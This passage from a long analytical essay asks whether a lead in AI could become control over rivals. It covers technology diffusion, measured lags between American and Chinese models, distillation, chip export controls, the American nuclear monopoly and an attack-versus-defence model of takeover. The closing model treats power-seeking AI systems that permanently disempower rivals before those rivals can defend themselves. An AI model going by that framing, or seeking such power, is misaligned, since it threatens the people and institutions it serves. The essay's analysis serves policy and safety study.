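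Each such deal makes both firms richer. People in the buyer's country also learn something about the technology, which reduces the seller's country's share of future world output, but neither firm bears that loss. Only the seller's government could prevent it, by banning sales that would have enriched its own citizens. British machine makers objected to this kind of ban. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc that wants to exclude authoritarian countries is most likely to attempt this, though a small group that had seized power might also try. He is less certain about this part of the essay than about any other.

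In the discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replied that diffusion alone would be far too slow. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times as fast as it would under human researchers, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and retool a factory. Their version would be obsolete by the time they finished.

Kokotajlo also expected rivals to stop learning much through leaks and spying. Soviet spies got atomic secrets from people who worked on the American bomb, but when AI systems do the research, no human employee needs to know the important details. He thought it would be much easier to stop the AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and that the leader's AI would also be better at defending computers against rivals' attacks.

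Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since someone copying a technology solves the same problem as its inventor but with extra clues. He also doubted that spying and hacking had ever accounted for more than a small part of the spread of knowledge. Selling products and publishing results probably mattered more.

It then turned out that Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had pictured superintelligent AI competing against unaided humans, while Davidson had assumed that the followers would use powerful AI too. A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose human engineers need two years to copy a product, and the leader's technology is advancing at a hundred times the old pace.

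| Follower's speed at copying, compared with unaided humans | Time needed to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times as fast | 2.4 months | 20 |
| 50 times as fast | 2 weeks | 4 |
| 100 times as fast | 1 week | 2 |

The last row leaves the follower no worse off than before AI, when it was also two years behind. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had AI workforces like the leader's, diffusion would be almost a hundred times as fast. Davidson agreed that six months could be a very large gap if AI improved as abruptly as in the forecasts Kokotajlo favours. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much cleverer. A follower with AI six months out of date might well then copy too slowly. Davidson and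 Kokotajlo also agreed that the leading companies would sell their products abroad.

They still disagreed about whether followers would have time to catch up. Davidson expected AI progress from better software alone to slow eventually, and followers to have AI nearly as good as the leader's soon afterwards. They would then have time to catch up if the physical economy still had years of rapid growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to be building factories and robots well before that slowdown. By the time the followers' AI was good enough, he thought, the leader would already control more than half of the world's useful industry and could cut them off. Davidson accepted that this would follow if the leader's industry grew that fast, but he thought it hard to know whether machines could double in number every three months or less at that stage.

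They also disagreed about whether the leader could manage without foreign firms. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it keeps much of its knowledge in employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the leader's rival, because even a much cleverer AI would need many months to build equivalent machines without its help. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy the company, bribe its staff, hire its suppliers or steal its data. He thought ASML was one of the best examples anyone could find of a firm that is hard to replace, and that most other industries would be much easier to bypass.

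Davidson thought the strongest argument was that the leader might use its head start to sabotage its rivals' AI projects. If that worked for several years, ASML would have no other AI developer to wait for. But this argument is about what a leader would do with its advantage, and it makes the speed at which knowledge would spread on its own less important.

The textile trade supports Kokotajlo on one point, because emigrants brought skills that machines and drawings could not, and a technology with no human experts could not spread from the leading country in this best-documented way. But a trained AI model, unlike a spinning mule, contains much of the skill needed to use it, so a follower that stole a copy would gain much of that skill too. The follower would still need enough chips to run the model, and Kokotajlo conceded that the United States would quickly overtake a small country with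 better AI if the United States had ten times as much computing power.

A follower might also rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's products. Davidson thought if several American suppliers were competing, they would probably let foreign customers do this, especially if the products belonged to somebody else. A single company that supplied the AI and also made the products would have a strong reason to forbid it.

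### When developers give the knowledge away

A leader can also choose to share what it knows. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if AI developers promptly released all their source code and published their ideas freely. He expects the race to be closer at the end, because developers with the same algorithms can differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them will be near the frontier. He therefore thinks openness would make both a singleton and the capture of the future by a small group less likely. He treats these as separate outcomes because a singleton might represent many people's wishes.

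Even with full openness, the inventor would have a short lead, because others need time and effort to learn to use a published idea. Firms that do their own research usually learn faster, which is one reason they do research even when they could copy the results from others.

Bostrom expected openness to shift power towards the already rich. Governments and large firms can buy computing power, and governments can to some extent control it, whereas a secret algorithmic breakthrough might happen anywhere. He thought a small company was more likely to find a crucial idea than to acquire most of the world's computers.

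In one important exception, openness would make a small group more likely to end up in control. This could happen if the world already had more than enough computing power and only one last idea were missing. If all research is secret, each developer has to make every discovery itself, and a group twice the size of another has more than twice its chance of finishing first. If everything up to the last idea is public, all groups start from the same knowledge and a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size, so a tiny group might win.

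He also warned that a closer race, though it protects a multipolar order, could push every developer to skip precautions. A developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe can take that time and stay ahead only if every rival is at least six months behind. It would also need a large enough lead to use a safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

When Bostrom wrote, the large companies presented their latest work at conferences, partly because talented researchers wanted recognition and preferred employers who let them publish. The leading American companies now keep far more of their work private. In December 2026, discoveries in cryptography led to a public dispute over how much these companies should disclose.

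### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in encryption

Publication had caused little trouble earlier in the year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

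Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates they made the discoveries.

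The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research and finish it. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

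The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports being careful about what one discloses, particularly when users need time to fix their systems, but opposes slowing down discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

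The two separate discoveries support her, since neither company needed a leak from the other. VandeHei also reports that Google had told the government of similar progress, though to a lesser extent. But all three are American companies with some of the best models in the world. Their results show that leaders at about the same level find the same things at about the same time, and are much weaker evidence about a laboratory a year behind.

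The joint statement also revealed that AI can find such weaknesses, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. This is the easiest kind of knowledge for rivals to learn. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing it, since they had to give people a reason to change their encryption. A pause might have left less for a spy to steal, but it could not have undone this disclosure.

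Defenders only need to keep the discovery secret until they have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace theirs over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A country that wanted an advantage over its rivals from the same discovery would have to exploit it before those rivals replaced their vulnerable systems.

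## How large the gaps between AI developers are

AI already speeds up its own developers' work to some extent, so premises 2 and 3 can already be tested. If the benefits compounded and stayed with the leader, the best models should be pulling further ahead of the rest. So far, the top American companies are about a month apart, and most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. These gaps have grown on some tests and shrunk on others.

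### Measured lags

Most published lags are measured from the day the leader first reached the follower's current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated them for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. On 3 December the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

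A lag like this grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it for download on 4 November. Lags measured at release are therefore easier to compare over time, and Raschka's figures show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Ergo.

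Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines tests of varying difficulty into one score, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Two government bodies also run their own tests, some of them unpublished. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared both models' hacking abilities with those of closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own hacking index.

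| Follower | Source and type of test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average | Epoch AI, general | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight models, average | Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, general | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
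| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general | December 2026 | 3 months |

Epoch AI also puts the open-weight gap at 8 points on its index. It reports that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Followers improving at that pace would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month lag understates this time because it measures how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level.

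The trend differs from one index to another. On Artificial Analysis's older Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight lag fell from about 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months the following May. In hacking, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the followers had narrowed it by the time of AISI's July figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

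### Changes of first place

OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the start of 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro at 154. Google took the lead on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, and OpenAI retook it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 in April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) gives the model's score as 160.

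First place changed hands three times in less than six months. Each time, the new leader was ahead by about one point, or roughly a month of progress. The uncertainty around each score spans about ten points, so the order may have been wrong. On the Intelligence Index, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tied at 57 in the spring, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*.

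Epoch AI found that American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and an American model still led in December 2026. This national lead matters more to a multipolar world order than the competition among American companies, which are all subject to the same government.

### The gaps as ratios

Scores on Epoch AI's index have no natural zero, so they can't show that one model is 5% better than another, but the lengths of the tasks that models can complete can be compared as a ratio. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length is 1.74 times as long. That ratio follows from Mozilla's estimate that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, since 2^(4.4/5.5)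 is 1.74. With the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reports, the same lag would give a ratio of about 2.1.

Mozilla also estimates that the open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. But scaling01 fitted trend lines to Epoch AI's index and found that the Chinese line never meets the American one, so extrapolation is weak evidence about whether the gap will close.

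CAISI's scale gives a larger ratio. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap in success rates would be much smaller on an easy task that both models nearly always solve.

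### Why released models understate the lead

The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how much the measured gap between developers depends on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the old rule of thumb of a six-to-eight-month lead no longer held.

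scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index. More than half of that index's weight goes to agentic and short programming tasks, which are useful, but developers can also train for them directly. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the lag was about five months.

The gap in hacking was wider still. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

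Old tests also hide differences because nearly all good models get close to full marks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. But on an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 42% and Mythos Preview at 80%. Developers can't tune their models to unpublished tests either. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on unpublished ones. V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI found it was eight months behind.

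Developers also hold back their best models. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equally good, on 9 June. Comparisons of public models that spring therefore missed up to three and a half months of Anthropic's progress. Trailing developers hold models back too, but scaling01 suspects that American companies test theirs longer before release, perhaps by a month.

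In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview's limited release. Moonshot probably did so a little sooner. When its Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview, it was already ahead of Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. This is one of the few forward-looking lags that have ended, and it was more than twice the 95-day lag that Raschka gives for Kimi K3.

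### What keeps the followers close

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a fast follower. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it did not describe the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its model 130 days later. *How far behind are open models?* measured a smaller gap between open and closed models at that point than at any other time before the study.

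DeepSeek also published its method. Its engineers gave an existing model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. Training then made the model more likely to reason in the ways that had led to right answers. Rivals no longer had to guess how to build such a model, and other developers soon used similar methods.

The engineers then trained smaller models, built by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. The smaller models gained much of R1's skill without the same training. This technique is called distillation, and DeepSeek was openly distilling its own model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of doing the same to American models without permission, by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the models' answers.

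Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much distillation helps them. scaling01 thinks at least some of their progress comes from it, but points out that catching up is easier anyway when developers can see from the frontier what to aim for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. That would make sense, since American companies block much hacking work in their public models, so a developer copying them would have fewer answers to collect.

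Followers also need less computing power than the leaders once did. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 scored 16 points higher than the first GPT-4, released two years earlier, with about a fifth of the training computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after it, with perhaps an eleventh of the training computation. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even if that figure is much too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used far less computation.

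When CAISI tested another Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working near the frontier. A setback at one of them would therefore not necessarily widen the gap between the United States and China.

### What could separate them

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the American company Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. These figures cover only production, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad. Another estimate in the same paper is that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. That is still far larger than the ratio of about two in task length, so a large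 advantage in chips has so far produced a modest one in models.

Anthropic expects a lead in computing power to bring a larger advantage in future. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, which need chips, and AI systems that do research need chips too. A lead in computing power would then produce a lead in methods, which is the feedback that premise 2 requires.

Capital and customers could have a similar effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback, which makers of downloadable models mostly don't see. Sytsma's model calls this learning from deployment and treats it as one link in the flywheel. *My bets on open models* also argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. The company behind GLM-5.2 had revenue of only $105 million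 in 2025, but CAISI notes that investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, so it can raise money that it does not yet earn.

American export controls long covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not Chinese companies' use of them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in south-east Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

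*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each new model is two months behind when it comes out, a six-month release cycle lets the lag grow to eight months before the next release, with an average of five. A twelve-month cycle lets it grow to fourteen months, with an average of eight. With less computing power, each model would probably also start further behind.

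No measurement yet shows what the rule has done. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before the rule took effect, and laboratories may have other finished models they have not yet released.

### Whether a lead can last

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict remote access and the sale of chipmaking equipment, and prevent distillation. In its favourable scenario, China matches the capabilities of America's 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030, and the lead is still growing. In the unfavourable one, Washington does nothing further and Chinese models remain a few months behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, the leader's models could complete tasks 8 times as long as the follower's with a 12-month lead, and 64 times as long with a 24-month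 lead.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and its paper argues for a policy. The paper describes a continuing competition with no finish line and expects several American laboratories to share the lead. It does not predict that one power will control the rest. It also warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster. Lower prices would help China do this. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, but $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese.

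The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. One assumption behind that idea is that moving faster produces a lasting advantage, and Abiri replies that AI is software that spreads quickly. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In his view, a country that drops its safeguards takes a permanent loss in exchange for a lead that lasts months.

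That figure, from Stanford University's AI Index, compares ratings based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much better the American models were. The data also end in early 2025, around the time of R1, when followers were unusually close. But later measurements support Abiri's broader point, since none of the estimates for 2026 puts the best Chinese models a year or more behind.

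Anthropic accepts that the gap is small and blames two loopholes, distillation and rented American chips. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large the gap would be without them. Closing both could produce the lead Anthropic wants if followers depend mainly on them to stay close, but it would achieve much less if followers depend mainly on published research and good engineers. Followers have always had all four, so the record so far can't show how much each one matters. The new chip rule may help to separate their effects over the next year or two.

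Abiri's conclusion about safety rules doesn't necessarily follow from short leads, either. A state might value a lead of a few months if it expected something decisive to happen during that time.

### What past gaps can show about faster progress

Rivals have trailed the leading AI developers by only a short time for several years, so being first with useful AI has not so far been enough to build a long lead. But a lead could be compounding even if the lag in months stays steady, as Davidson's hyperbolic example shows. A compounding lead would show up first as a growing gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models grew from 7 points to 8 between October 2025 and May 2026, a change too small to mean much.

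The acceleration of 2024 is more informative. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Under Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the followers' lag in months should have roughly halved if all research were shared. The lag fell by more than half on the Intelligence Index between late 2024 and mid-2026, but other measures show a smaller reduction or none. Followers seem to share in much of the leaders' progress, though the data are too rough to estimate the share.

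If AI took over most AI research, the same lag would mean a much larger ratio between the leader's task length and the follower's. With a four-month lag, the ratio would be 16 if task length doubled every month, and about 400 if it doubled every two weeks.

The follower might also have less access to the leader's work. Distillation requires a model that the leader has released, so a laboratory that kept its best systems for its own research would prevent followers from distilling them. Fable 5 reached the public three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would withhold the equivalent of almost three years of progress at the 2026 pace.

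## From a technological lead to control over others

Premise 4 contains two claims, that a leader with a decisive lead can keep its rivals down and that it will. Some countries have been far ahead of an opponent and still failed to control it. Others may have had the chance to control a rival and not taken it.

### Being stronger and being in control

The United States had much better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz, who writes on AI policy for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses these wars to argue that great superiority is not enough to subdue a weaker country. That is only half right for Afghanistan and Iraq. American forces overthrew the Afghan government in about two months and the Iraqi one in about three weeks, but they then failed to build the governments they wanted without more casualties and spending than American voters would keep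 accepting.

The size of the lead a developer needs therefore depends on what it wants. If it only wants to stop a rival's research, it has to destroy some laboratories and prevent anyone from rebuilding them. To become a singleton in Bostrom's sense, it would also have to collect taxes, settle borders and put down revolts, tasks that have always taken many cooperative people.

Mateusz's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age tools and have met outsiders with violence. No industrial country has managed to impose its will there in a morally acceptable way. But Mateusz acknowledges that none has had much reason to, and India forbids landings. A government that did not care about the islanders could easily take the island, so the example is mostly evidence about countries' willingness to impose control rather than their ability.

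A leader could also have an advantage that is large but not decisive. Mateusz imagines an America strong enough to win a war against China and its partners, though with heavy losses. It would get its way more often in negotiations but would still have to compromise.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until August 1949. This is a hard case for the four-premise argument, because a four-year monopoly on the most destructive weapon yet made did not produce a singleton.

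One reason is that it had very few bombs. The table combines official figures from the Department of Energy's 1994 fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with year-end estimates from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the NRDC, an American environmental group. The official counts from 1946 onward are for the middle of the year, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of figures.

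| Year | Bombs, official count | Combined yield in kilotons | Bombs at year's end, NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The early arsenal was weaker than even these figures suggest. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Factories were short of explosive castings and of initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction. Hardly anyone knew the true state of the arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

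Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them, and the Air Force had about thirty of these in 1948. The bombers needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet targets. A team of about forty men took two days to assemble each bomb.

In September 1945, Major General Lauris Norstad estimated that the United States would need at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, for a war against the Soviet Union. The stockpile reached 123 only in the first half of 1949, a few months before the American nuclear monopoly ended.

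By then the planners had become less confident. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The German invasion had killed roughly ten times as many Soviet people, and the Soviet Union had won that war.

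In the discussion under Katja Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, one reader suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few nuclear weapons, quickly built more and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The small size of the American stockpile supports the second reader's argument, at least before 1949.

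### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. In July the Central Intelligence Agency had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States had overestimated its lead by about four years.

Spies had helped the Soviet program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was close to a copy of it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and a shortage of uranium ore delayed them for much of the time. Without the spies, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. By the official count, the United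 States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, the second figure being close to what Norstad had wanted.

The United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb gave it little power to coerce anyone. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

The United States also tried to turn its lead into a permanent arrangement by negotiation. A committee chaired by David Lilienthal and advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international agency for atomic energy. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on a blog about nuclear history, the agency would have controlled the world's uranium, inspected every plant that used much of it, allowed peaceful uses and banned weapons. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946.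 Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections, and the talks stalled.

The agency would have governed only one technology, so it would not have been a singleton. But it would have stopped every rival from catching up, as predicted in premise 4, and the leader would eventually have had to accept the same limits.

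Some people wanted to use or threaten force. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In 1950, after the Soviet test, the Secretary of the Navy publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Air Force suspended a general who said he was ready to bomb Soviet atomic plants. Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast that September. NSC-68, a policy paper written for him a few months earlier, had argued against it because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

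### Which premise failed

Premise 2 failed most clearly. Atomic bombs did not help anyone design new ones, except through what engineers learned by testing them. The 1948 tests, for example, confirmed designs that used scarce material more efficiently. Better designs and factories more than tripled the official count of US bombs between 1948 and 1949 and raised it by about three-quarters the following year. None of this slowed the Soviet project, and the bombing of Hiroshima had shown Soviet leaders that a bomb was possible.

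Premise 3 also failed, if a decisive lead means being able to defeat the Soviet Union at will. The four-year American lead would have been long enough if atomic bombs had been plentiful from the start, but they became plentiful only as the lead was ending.

The nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that American leaders were too decent to use their advantage, because they never had one they could be sure of. The years just after it are a better test. By later estimates, the Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950 and 120 in 1953, when the official American counts were 299 and 1,169, and it had few ways of reaching American cities. The United States did not attack then either. But the Soviet army could still have overrun Europe, so restraint was prudent as well as moral.

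Losing its atomic monopoly also made the United States hurry. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, records that the Soviet test led to pressure for a "superweapon", the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, so the American lead in hydrogen weapons was shorter than its lead in atomic weapons.

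### A race between attack and defence

A temporary lead is enough to gain control over rivals if the leader strikes before they can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled this idea in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. The model's actors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic would be the same for laboratories or states.

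The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs, once it exists, to be at large and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Attack time is how long it then needs to carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it then needs to complete a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the follower's takeoff begins than the leader's.

An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. A finished defence stops any attack.

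If the leader's takeoff begins at time zero, its attack is ready at

takeoff + attack

The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at

lag + takeoff + defence

The leader wins if the first sum is smaller than the second. Takeoff time appears in both and cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence

In this model, a longer takeoff delays both sides equally, so it does not affect who finishes first. Bostrom does compare the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, but for him a leader wins by being much stronger at some moment, and strength plays no part in this model. The result also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. A follower that stole or copied the leader's work might finish its takeoff faster, and each day saved would shorten the lag by a day.

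The condition favours the attacker. Even if defending is as quick as attacking, the leader wins if there is any lag. The leader is also certain to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack, because the follower is still in its takeoff when the attack comes.

Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as normally distributed. The leader wins if its margin, which is lag plus defence minus attack, is above zero. They give two examples, in which the unit could be days.

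| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average margin | Standard deviation of margin | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 60 (± 3) | 6 (± 1) | 3 (± 1) | 57 | 3.3 | Almost 1 |
| Second example | 15 (± 3) | 30 (± 3) | 3 (± 1) | −12 | 4.4 | About 0.003 |

The average margin in the first example is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. Its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 1² + 1², or 3.3. Zero is therefore about 17 standard deviations below the average, and the leader practically cannot lose. In the second example the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

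The second result depends heavily on how uncertain the inputs are. Tripling all three standard deviations would raise the leader's chance from 0.3% to about 18%. A lag of 27 days instead of 15 would raise it to 50%. In the first example, tripling the standard deviations changes almost nothing.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attacks will be faster than defences, citing evidence from computer security. Suppose a system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random. There is a 99% chance that the defender has not repaired the flaw the attacker found. Defence becomes reliable only when the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the defender may eventually gain the advantage if both sides keep spending more.

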